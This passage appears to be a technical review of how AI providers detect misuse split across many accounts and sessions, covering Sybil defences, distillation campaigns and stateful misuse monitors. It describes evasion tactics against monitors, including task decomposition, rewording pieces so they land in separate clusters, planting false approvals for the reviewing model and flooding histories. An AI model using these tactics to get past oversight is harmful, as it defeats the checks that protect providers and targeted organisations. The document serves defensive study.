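The requests that people write to their agents can contain better evidence than the agents' own prose. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can link online accounts that belong to the same person. A model first extracts personal details from each account's posts, such as occupation, location and interests. A search then finds the accounts with the most similar details, and a model that reasons at length picks the best candidate. The system discards guesses below a chosen confidence level. The search serves as blocking, and the confidence level as the upper threshold.

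In one test, researchers removed names and links, then had the system search about 89,000 accounts on the discussion site Hacker News for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99 percent of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1 percent of those accounts. The search alone found 4.4 percent, and an older method that compared fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, found 0.1 percent.

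Another test split Reddit users' histories into two parts, at least a year apart, and included users who had no counterpart. The researchers calculated that even if only 1 user in 10,000 had a counterpart among the 10,000 candidates, the system would find at least 9 percent of the counterparts, with 90 percent of its guesses right. At that rate, only one pair in 100 million is a true pair, ten times rarer than in the provider's example. The estimate is uncertain at such low rates, but it suggests that free text can sometimes provide much stronger evidence than all four fields in the score for B and C.

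The system relied mainly on what people wrote about, and much less on how they wrote, so it needs users who reveal something about themselves. When Lermen and colleagues linked Reddit users through the films they discussed, recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for users with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more. A plan divided among accounts may reveal very little about the user. In the four-session example, the user of account B asks for a file to be tidied and the user of account C asks for one to be uploaded, which is closer to the case of one shared film.

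The people in these tests were also not trying to hide from the system. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their own LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in other settings, but argue that wrong guesses should not become more common. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for a controller who has a model write every request or who plants details about somebody else. A provider could add the system's verdict to the score as another field and measure m and u on pairs the provider has checked itself. The system would also link the accounts of harmless people who keep two for privacy, so such a link should not count as evidence of wrongdoing.

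### Evidence from accounts run by agents

No published study appears to have applied the Fellegi-Sunter method to accounts run by AI agents or measured m and u for them. The closest work is *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which studied nine days of activity on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post. It looked for four signs that agents shared an operator: identical posts or comments, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differ only by a number, and agents that reply to themselves.

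Of about 27,000 agents, 3,734 (13.7 percent) showed at least one sign, but only 20 showed three or more. The evidence includes a family of names with 141 numbered variants and a pair of agents that were active together in 61 of 64 periods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign.

That figure is doubtful because it counts each sign equally and does not account for how often unrelated agents would show it. A reply to oneself involves only one account, so it is not evidence about whether two accounts have the same controller. Agents were busiest during American and European working hours, so some overlap in the active hours of unrelated agents is likely. About half of all comments were exact copies of other comments, so u for identical text may be high as well.

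In the largest operation in the study, agents with 136 different names posted the same short command 2,411 times to create units of a digital token called CLAW. A single operator could have run all 136 agents, but unrelated people who wanted the token would have had to post the same command. Identical wording would be much stronger evidence of a shared controller in a long message that unrelated people had no common reason to send. To distinguish between the two explanations, an investigator could check whether the agents also matched in ways the command did not dictate, such as having similar names or posting in the same minutes.

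## Limiting and detecting identities created in bulk

Match weights help an overseer decide which existing accounts belong together, but a controller who loses one group of accounts can open another. A service therefore also needs to limit how many accounts one party can obtain and quickly find large groups of accounts that one party controls. Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party poses as many independent parties.

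### Douceur's argument

Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack" in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator. Such a network might keep a file on five computers in case some of them fail or cheat. If one party runs all five under different names, the extra copies offer no protection.

In Douceur's model, a computer knows the others only through their messages, and no trusted authority vouches for anyone. Two strangers can then prove that they are distinct only by completing a task that one of them could not complete alone. The task might be to reply within a short time, store a large amount of random data, or solve a computing puzzle before a deadline. Douceur proved four limits on what such tests can achieve:

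- A party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest one.
- If the network tests newcomers one after another, a single party can create any number of identities by reusing the same machine for each test.
- If the network admits anyone whom *q* members vouch for, a party that already holds *q* identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
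- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* members. In a network of 1,000 honest members that requires 10 vouchers, the attacker gets 100 identities.

A network without an authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, the whole network tests every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

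The result depends most on the absence of an authority. A model provider is an authority over its own accounts, so Douceur's argument does not rule out an effective limit there. But the provider still needs some way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. Douceur also warned about systems that rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a service that allows one account per internet address relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and a controller can rent thousands of addresses.

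### The price of an account

A provider can make accounts costly by requiring a payment, a phone number or an identity document. Suppose a plan needs 60 suspicious actions and the provider blocks each account when it attempts its fifth. Each account can complete four, so the controller needs at least 60/4 = 15 accounts. Fifteen accounts cost $30 at $2 each and $3,000 at $200 each.

The provider could instead stop accounts sooner, but honest users sometimes set off alarms too. The last column below assumes 100,000 honest accounts that each cause half a false alarm a month on average, at random:

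| Provider stops an account at its | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $200 each | Honest accounts stopped per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth suspicious action | 15 | $30 | $3,000 | about 17 |
| Third | 30 | $60 | $6,000 | about 1,400 |
| Second | 60 | $120 | $12,000 | about 9,000 |

Stopping accounts at the second action quadruples the attacker's cost but affects about 500 times as many honest users. Raising the price to $200 multiplies the cost by 100 without stopping anyone by mistake, but every honest customer has to pay it. The provider faces much the same problem as Douceur's network, because a price the poorest honest customer can afford will be trivial for a wealthy attacker. Money does have one advantage over computing puzzles, since an attacker can't spend the same $200 on the next account.

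Whether $3,000 is enough to deter an attacker depends on how much the attacker expects to gain. It would deter a spammer who hopes to earn $500, but probably not someone stealing a valuable customer database.

A controller who knows the limit can also retire each account after four actions, so the provider never stops any of them. The provider can counter this by counting suspicious actions across all accounts that appear to share a controller, and stopping the whole group at the fifth. To avoid that, the controller has to give each account its own payment method, connection and style of request, which may well cost more than the accounts themselves.

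The common checks are fairly easy to get around. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials* that people can obtain virtual payment cards and virtual phone numbers, use AI to fake a selfie with a driving licence, or buy photographs of strangers holding their passports. They cite a rough estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

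Prices for established accounts can be much higher. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts on 11 marketplaces, worth more than $64 million in total, or about $1,700 each. But buyers may be paying for followers, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of a new account with a model provider.

Some attackers pay nothing because they steal access. In a case Anthropic reported in September 2026, criminals used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A fee or identity check at registration would not have prevented this, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

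### Ranking accounts by their links to real users

On a social network, a controller can create fake accounts easily but has to persuade real people to befriend them. Several detection systems therefore assume that few friendships connect fake accounts to real users. They use *random walks*, paths that move at each step from one account to a randomly chosen friend. A short walk from a real user seldom reaches a fake account, because few friendships lead to one.

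SybilGuard and SybilLimit were early systems of this kind, in which one user accepts another if their random walks meet. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues explain in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* that these systems need many walks, which takes a lot of computation on a big network. They also found little evidence that companies had widely adopted such methods.

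Their own system, SybilRank, calculates where walks would end without simulating each one. Suppose three real users are friends with one another, three fake accounts are too, and one real user has befriended one fake. The service gives one unit of trust to a real user it has checked. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After three steps, the trust looks like this:

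| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1 (checked) | 2 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| Real 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.146 |
| Real 3 (befriended Fake 1) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.116 |
| Fake 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| Fake 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| Fake 3 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.028 |

SybilRank ranks accounts by trust per friend, so the fakes come last. Because it divides by the number of friends, fakes gain nothing by befriending one another. With enough steps, all six accounts in the example would reach the same score of 0.071, so SybilRank stops after a small number of steps, which grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

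Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. Based on samples, they estimated that nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5 percent of the accounts that users had reported as abusive were fake. They estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in 570 hours using the ranking, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports.

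Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped to about 50 percent and then to 10 percent, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. SybilRank's precision was high at the bottom of the list, but the share of all fakes it found is unknown because Tuenti kept the total number confidential.

*Íntegro* (2015) addresses this weakness by predicting which real users are likely to befriend fake accounts and using those predictions in the ranking. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later trial at Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank.

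### Finding accounts that act in step

Someone who runs thousands of accounts usually has a limited number of machines and a deadline, so the accounts tend to do similar things at similar times. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that looks for this pattern. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as an internet address or a "liked" page, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions across both accounts.

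Suppose two accounts upload photos from the same address, one at 9:00, 12:00, 15:00 and 18:00, and the other at 9:20, 12:10, 15:30 and 21:00. Three uploads match and each account has one left over, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. SynchroTrap links pairs above a chosen similarity and groups the linked accounts into clusters. Facebook's security team discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid punishing real users.

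In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked samples and found that over 99 percent of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed most of them. In a reviewed sample of accounts that had installed rogue apps, only 28.6 percent were fake. Attackers had taken over most of the others with malware or by deceiving their owners, so a higher price for new accounts would have had little effect on these takeovers.

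Attackers can try to avoid detection by spreading their actions over more time, addresses or targets. Cao and colleagues prove that even an attacker with unlimited accounts can use only a limited number of them from one address undetected. If the monitoring period contains *w* time windows, that number is at most the number of ways to choose half of the *w* windows. But with one-hour windows over a week, *w* is 168 and the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit is probably far lower, though the proof provides no useful figure for it. Spreading out also costs attackers money and delays their work, which is a more practical obstacle.

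### What carries over to AI agents

A new account with a model provider usually has no friend connections, so SybilRank could not rank it. Even at Tuenti, the researchers set aside very recent users, and account C in the four-session example was opened on the day of the upload. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a faster system at Facebook, SybilEdge, which assesses new users by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. It performs well after only a few requests, but it would not work for an agent that uploads a file, because the agent sends no friend requests.

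Some agents do use social networks, where the assumption that fake accounts have few real friends may no longer hold. That assumption depends on the effort it takes to win people over, and Adler and colleagues suggest that AI agents may have far more patience than people for running many long deceptions at once.

Synchrony is easy to measure for agents but harder to interpret. An accounting firm might start 2,000 agent instances at nine o'clock every morning to read invoices, using one IP address. If each instance had its own account, SynchroTrap would group them into a large cluster with almost perfect similarity. The firm could avoid this by running them under one customer account and recording the delegation chains, since instances that openly share a controller are not Sybils. The provider could then concentrate on accounts that act at the same times but present themselves as unrelated.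 It would still have to rule out accounts that are synchronized only because a popular agent product starts every customer's work on the hour, so SynchroTrap's 99 percent precision at Facebook is unlikely to hold for agents.

Accounts carrying out a divided plan may also not act in sync. Accounts A, B and C each did a different job, and three accounts are far below Facebook's minimum of 200. SynchroTrap is designed for many accounts doing the same thing, such as a pool that sends similar prompts in parallel. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) has a more relevant aim, because it identifies accounts controlled by networks of hijacked computers even when they post nothing malicious. Its researchers tested it on a webmail service and four social networks, where the accounts belonged to people.

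Account fees and identity checks carry over most easily, because they require neither friendships nor a pattern of activity. The provider should apply them to customers, not instances. If it charged per instance, the accounting firm would pay for 2,000 accounts every morning, while the thief in the example would pay for three.

### The distillation accounts

The largest published cases of bulk accounts at a model provider involve distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

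Anthropic connected the accounts through internet addresses, the metadata of requests, and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms. The details differed by developer:

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that joined the accounts or identified the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
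| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The DeepSeek accounts resemble the groups that SynchroTrap finds. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, a change that would be hard to explain by chance.

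Many of the prompts were harmless on their own. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Anthropic noticed a pattern only because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The developers also reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers.

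These campaigns grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July.

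The September figures also show why a limit on each account's activity is not enough. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Xiaomi sent about 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days. That is about 13 per account per day, and a busy programmer could easily send more.

A higher price per account would not have helped much either. At $200 each, 25,000 accounts would cost $5 million, or about 3 cents for each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Anthropic also reports that resellers use stolen cards and API keys, in which case the cardholder or key owner pays.

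Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. If it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require an account holder to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Most customers therefore avoid the check, but so does any abusive account that raises no suspicion. Anthropic's reports do not give the rate at which unrelated accounts show the same signs, so outsiders can't estimate how many honest customers it has linked by mistake.

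### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a limit based on the number of people instead of on money. A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. For example, a government could issue a credential to everybody with a tax number, after checking that the person did not already have a credential. The holder then shows a service that the credential is valid by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing anything else.

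The design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credential to link the holder's activity at different services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. Each service knows the holder by a separate pseudonym, so it can limit the number of accounts per person and keep out someone it has suspended without learning the person's name.

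The case for the credential is that AI has weakened other checks. Software can imitate a person's writing, face and browsing, but it can't go to an office in person. A person could also use the credential to vouch for an honest agent, and a service could recognise that several agents have the same principal. Adler and colleagues give the example of an auction in which a buyer sends several agents to make low offers so that the seller underestimates an item's value.

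Adler and colleagues also consider the objection that people may not trust their proposal's promise of anonymity and so could avoid speaking freely. They answer that issuers should store as little information as possible and accept outside audits. The technical protection covers only the credential itself, and they acknowledge that websites could still track people by other means and that a dishonest service could trick users into uploading identity documents.

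Exclusion is harder to solve. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues suggest having several kinds of issuer, offering alternatives for people whose circumstances change, and requiring the credential only for extra features while leaving basic access open. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity, so a credential that is easier to get could bring some of them online. These replies are reasonable, but if basic access requires no credential, attackers can use basic accounts too.

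Having several issuers also limits the power of any one of them, but it lets each person hold several credentials. If a service accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person could open 15 accounts, exactly enough for the plan with 60 suspicious actions. The privacy protection would prevent the service from using the credentials to link those accounts.

A verified person can also lend or sell an account, or let an agent run it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI, to appear if services set no limits. They recommend credentials that expire or require the holder to verify again, which would force a buyer to keep paying the seller. A controller who needs only three verified accounts could probably still afford them.

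## Finding a split plan in live traffic

A controller who needs only three accounts can pass every check at registration. The provider then has to recognise the plan from the requests themselves, before the last step. A *stateful monitor* tries to do this by assessing each new request together with evidence kept from earlier ones. It can't reread all earlier traffic for every request, so its designers have to decide which earlier requests belong with the new one.

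### From one conversation to one account

The first monitors for divided tasks followed a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes DecomposedHarm, an early dataset of harmful agent tasks split into steps that look harmless. Inserting unrelated harmless requests between the steps made the harm harder to recognise. An attacker can also get past a single-conversation monitor by starting a new conversation.

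In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that track requests by account. They simulated users who mixed harmless requests with fragments of questions that well-guarded models refuse, including 50 about biology. Their simplest monitor gave a classifier the user's latest requests, but fewer than 100 at a time, so an attacker could push out the harmful ones by sending more harmless ones. A better version kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they were.

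The researchers measured the gain by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Judging users by their kept requests instead of each request alone raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. Attackers could still raise the false-positive rate by adding enough harmless requests. The design also assumes the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable account. In the four-session example, accounts A, B and C would each have a separate list with one mildly suspicious entry.

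### Clustering requests from every account

In *Stateful Online Monitoring*, Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their monitor groups requests by content, regardless of who sent them. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which sees only the current session, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the session's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
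3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the request to the nearest cluster and adjusts the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score, and discards duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a second language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

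Before a cluster's total can trigger a review, several of its entries must also exceed a minimum score. Suppose the monitor requires three entries of at least 0.1 that add up to at least 0.7, and that the four sessions receive these invented scores:

| Session | Request | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the customer table | 0.20 |
| 2 | Reformat the file | 0.15 |
| 3 | Upload the result to an outside address | 0.40 |
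| 4 | Read a price list | 0.02 |

No single score would trigger a standard monitor. If the first three requests fall into one cluster, their scores total 0.75 when the upload request arrives in session 3, so the second model receives the export, reformatting and upload requests together. Session 4's request scores too low to change the outcome, even if it falls into the same cluster. If session 2's request falls into a different cluster, the total is only 0.60 and the upload goes ahead.

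An ordinary customer mailing could produce the same total, and the second model would then have to classify the mailing as harmless from its text alone.

Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript. If the provider has a million earlier transcripts in 2,000 clusters, it makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Clustering everything again for each request would involve about 500 billion pairs. In general, for *N* transcripts, *M* clusters and embeddings of *d* numbers, the work grows with *dM* for comparing with the centres, *dN* for comparing with every transcript and *dN*² for clustering again.

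Clustering therefore serves the same purpose as blocking in record linkage and has the same weakness. If a session is put in the wrong cluster, the monitor may never compare it with the rest of its campaign. The second model takes the most compute, but few requests reach it. For about 99 percent of requests, the delay stayed close to that of a standard monitor.

### Recall and wrongly refused conversations

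To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues used the same kind of divided hacking exercises as before, with an orchestrator running gpt-oss-120b and sub-agents running the stronger GPT-5.2. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard exercises, but it solved 37 to 40 percent by delegating disguised pieces to the sub-agents. The researchers inserted 50 such attacks into recordings of harmless coding and web agents, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. Both the standard and the stateful monitor used GPT-4.1 mini.

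The last column below converts the false-positive rate into harmless conversations refused per million:

| Harmless traffic for each unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate | Wrongly refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
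| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 than the standard monitor while refusing the same number of harmless conversations. To catch 85 percent of campaigns, it refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard monitor.

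Even so, 43,000 wrong refusals per million is a lot, and at the base rate in the earlier calculation nearly all refusals would be mistakes. Refusing a single request does less damage than suspending an account, so a provider might accept this rate for refusals but not for suspensions.

Brown and colleagues say the advantage over a standard monitor also narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The amount can't be determined from the table, because its rows for 10 and 100 times as much harmless traffic use different false-positive rates.

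### Time to detection

A provider can't recall stolen data, so the timing of the monitor's alarm matters. *Time to detection* is the number of turns an attacker completes before the monitor flags a harmful one. The time is zero if the monitor stops the first harmful turn, and Brown and colleagues count the campaign's full length if the monitor misses it.

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor reduced the 99th percentile of this measure by about a third, from 37.2 harmful turns to 25.4. Part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns, since the stateful monitor caught 85.0 percent and the standard one only 68.3 percent. A provider that wanted to know how fast the monitor works would therefore need the times for caught campaigns separately.

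Counting turns also rewards a monitor for raising the alarm before there is good reason to. Pramod and colleagues instead give credit only if the first alarm falls within a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the four-session example, an alarm at session 1 would block a routine export, and an alarm after the upload would come too late.

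They tested 17 monitor designs on about 6,200 transcripts. The designs that judged the agent's actions, rather than the content of the conversation, reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks, but every design was poor at raising its first alarm inside the window. Each transcript was a single conversation containing all the evidence. Timing is probably harder when the steps are spread across accounts, because a monitor may have no sign of a plan until most steps are complete.

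### Two months of attempts to evade the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names, and they could see each request's suspicion score and cluster. Real attackers would not have this information, so in that respect the test was severe. It led Brown and colleagues to change the monitor in two ways:

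- Attackers could describe related tasks in different words, so that the pieces landed in neighbouring clusters and none collected enough evidence. The monitor now consults a set of related clusters for each request.
- Ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor now removes duplicates, ranks the entries by suspicion and shows the second model only the top ones.

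Keeping state also helped the monitor catch people trying to talk a model out of its safeguards, which the researchers had not expected. These people tend to reuse variants of the same attempt, even after they switch accounts. The monitor flagged such attempts more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

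The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which an attacker divided a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions, or 82 percent, in which attackers planted misleading text for the second model, such as false approvals. Any monitor that reads material from attackers can be misled this way, and pooling sessions gives attackers more places to put such text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts great effort into disguise can still complete part of a task.

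### How far puzzles and simulated traffic carry over

The harmful traffic came from security puzzles, which may be easier to cluster than real intrusions. In the published examples, the sub-agents examine the same few files and look for the same hidden string. A real campaign against thirty organisations would involve different systems, file names and languages, so its sessions might have less in common. But it may also repeat the same method against each target, which would give the monitor more similarities to find.

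The harmless recordings are a larger concern because they came from coding and web agents and probably contained few honest security testers, whose work is the hardest to tell from an attack. According to the second model's instructions, the test's policy can block legitimate defensive work. At a provider with many security customers, the false-positive rate could be well above 1.47 percent.

Harmful traffic was also much more common in the simulation than it is likely to be on a real service. The simulation did not test whether evidence would still be available after months, and a patient controller could wait until the provider had deleted the earlier transcripts.

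These differences affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between monitors, since both used the same model on the same traffic. Pooling should therefore improve detection when the parts of a plan resemble one another. A provider could measure the gain by running the monitor silently on its own traffic, planting test campaigns to estimate recall and checking a sample of the flags by hand.

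### Magnet and the inventory of capabilities

The pieces of a plan may have little text in common, as when a login page and an email are both parts of a fraud. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) addresses this by recording what each session produced. Experts first list the components that a given kind of attack needs. A language model then reads the agent's output from each session and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0).

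Magnet combines a user's sessions with a bitwise OR, which means that a component counts as present if any session produced it. If the company listed three components for the theft of customer data, its records would look like this:

| Session | Export of personal data | Reformatted copy | Transfer outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (account A) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (account B) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (account C) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
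| All three combined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Magnet flags a user who has collected a chosen share of the components, such as two out of three. The flag is easy to explain to a reviewer because it lists the components and the sessions that produced them. It doesn't depend on the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent.

Isak and Dressman first checked that dividing a task helps attackers. They tried two harmful tasks on nine models. On average, 18.7 percent of attempts succeeded when they put the whole task in one request, 26 percent when they spread it over one conversation, and 37.4 percent when they split it across separate sessions. Some models resisted equally well in all three cases.

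They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain comes from simply looking across sessions. Magnet scores only about two F1 points higher than the 20-message detector, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

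Magnet should have a clearer advantage when an attacker floods the history with copies of one suspicious session. The copies can crowd other evidence out of a list of 20 messages, but they add nothing to an inventory that already contains the component. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59 to 43 percent for the 20-message detector and from 73 to 66 percent for Magnet. But the results in between were erratic, and the 20-message detector reached 71 percent with 15 copies.

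An inventory that never shrinks may also cause trouble for honest users. Adding harmless sessions made little difference in the test, but Isak and Dressman drew many of those sessions from ordinary public chats. The inventory for an employee who prepares customer mailings would contain all three components of the data theft within a few weeks. Magnet also misses any attack whose components nobody has listed.

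### What each method loses when accounts are new

Magnet depends on a known user. If accounts A, B and C are new and unconnected, each has one component out of three, and none reaches the threshold. Isak and Dressman assume attackers do not spread their work across several accounts and leave that case to future research.

Clustering by content loses much less, because Brown and colleagues' monitor never relied on account history. But it can connect requests only by the similarity of their text. If the upload in session 3 doesn't mention customers, its embedding may be far from that of the export, and a shared account would have been useful evidence that the two sessions were linked.

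A provider could combine the two methods by keeping an inventory for each group of accounts that a match score has linked. The inventory would show all three components as soon as the provider linked A, B and C. But a false merge would do more harm than before, because an inventory for a reseller's account, or for a group that wrongly joined many customers, would soon contain the components of several attacks that nobody had planned.

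### Full logs against a memory of 50 entries

It might seem simpler to give a capable model the entire log and ask whether it contains an attack. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with CSTM-Bench, a set of simulated scenarios covering 26 types of attack. The attacks work in four ways, some of which occur together:

- Each session goes a little further than the last.
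- Sessions that look unrelated form an attack only in combination.
- An agent passes sensitive data through a harmless-looking intermediate, such as a weekly summary.
- Messages that are harmless in their own sessions become an instruction to the reviewing model when it reads them together.

The benchmark also has 28 harmless scenarios, of which 14 are ordinary and 14 are hard because they resemble attacks. In some of the hard ones, a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request. In others, parallel agents receive two halves of a legitimate instruction, which can look like collusion.

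Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, one read the full log, and one read a memory of at most 50 entries that a separate program had selected. In a second version of the benchmark, another model reworded the sessions that the first detector had flagged but kept details such as web addresses and file names.

| Detector | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, hard cases (of 14) |
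|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50-entry memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session detector caught every original attack, so detecting them did not require linking. It also raised false alarms in nine of the 14 hard cases. After the rewording, it missed 12 attacks, and the full-log detector caught only five of those.

The longest log filled less than 15 percent of the model's context, so space was not the problem. The detector had all the evidence, but the harmful part was small compared with the routine work around it. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result for an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Showing monitors more history did not help, but a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the agent.

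The advantage of the limited memory is uncertain. With 26 attacks, the 95 percent confidence intervals for catching reworded ones overlap, at roughly 54 to 86 percent for the memory and 32 to 68 percent for the full log. The rewording also targeted the single-session detector, not the program that selects entries for the memory. An attacker who knew how that program worked could try to make the important messages look unremarkable so that the program would leave them out of the 50 entries. Azarafrooz used only synthetic data and one family of models, and makes no claim about detection rates on real traffic.

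### When nothing connects the accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect divided plans without any account information. Requests for the parts of a plan often have little wording in common, so it trains one model to give fragments of the same harmful goal similar embeddings. A second, unmodified model helps keep the system from treating every discussion of a related subject as part of an attack. In a stream drawn from a dataset of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate detected more than 76 percent of harmful goals with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent.

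Four months later, a team with the same first author published *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reported a much less encouraging result. The paper begins by comparing two cases in which three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. In the first, one person owns all three accounts and combines the answers. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who each need one part for ordinary work. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on those records will treat them alike, however capable its model is.

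The number of harmless requests a monitor must refuse to stop the attack therefore depends on how many harmless people make the same requests. The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They calculated how well an ideal monitor could do if it knew exactly what each request would provide. When every harmless request came from a new identity, the monitor had to refuse 2.2 percent of the harmless requests to stop a quarter of the tasks, and 17.5 percent to stop all the tasks.

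Detecting an attack is easier when the monitor can recognise regular customers. If the harmless requests come from regulars and the attacker's come from newcomers, the ideal monitor can stop every attack while refusing about 0.8 percent of the harmless requests, but only if the attacker gives up after one refusal. If the monitor may refuse at most 1 percent of the harmless requests, 37 percent of attacks succeed with two attempts at each piece and 92 percent with sixteen.

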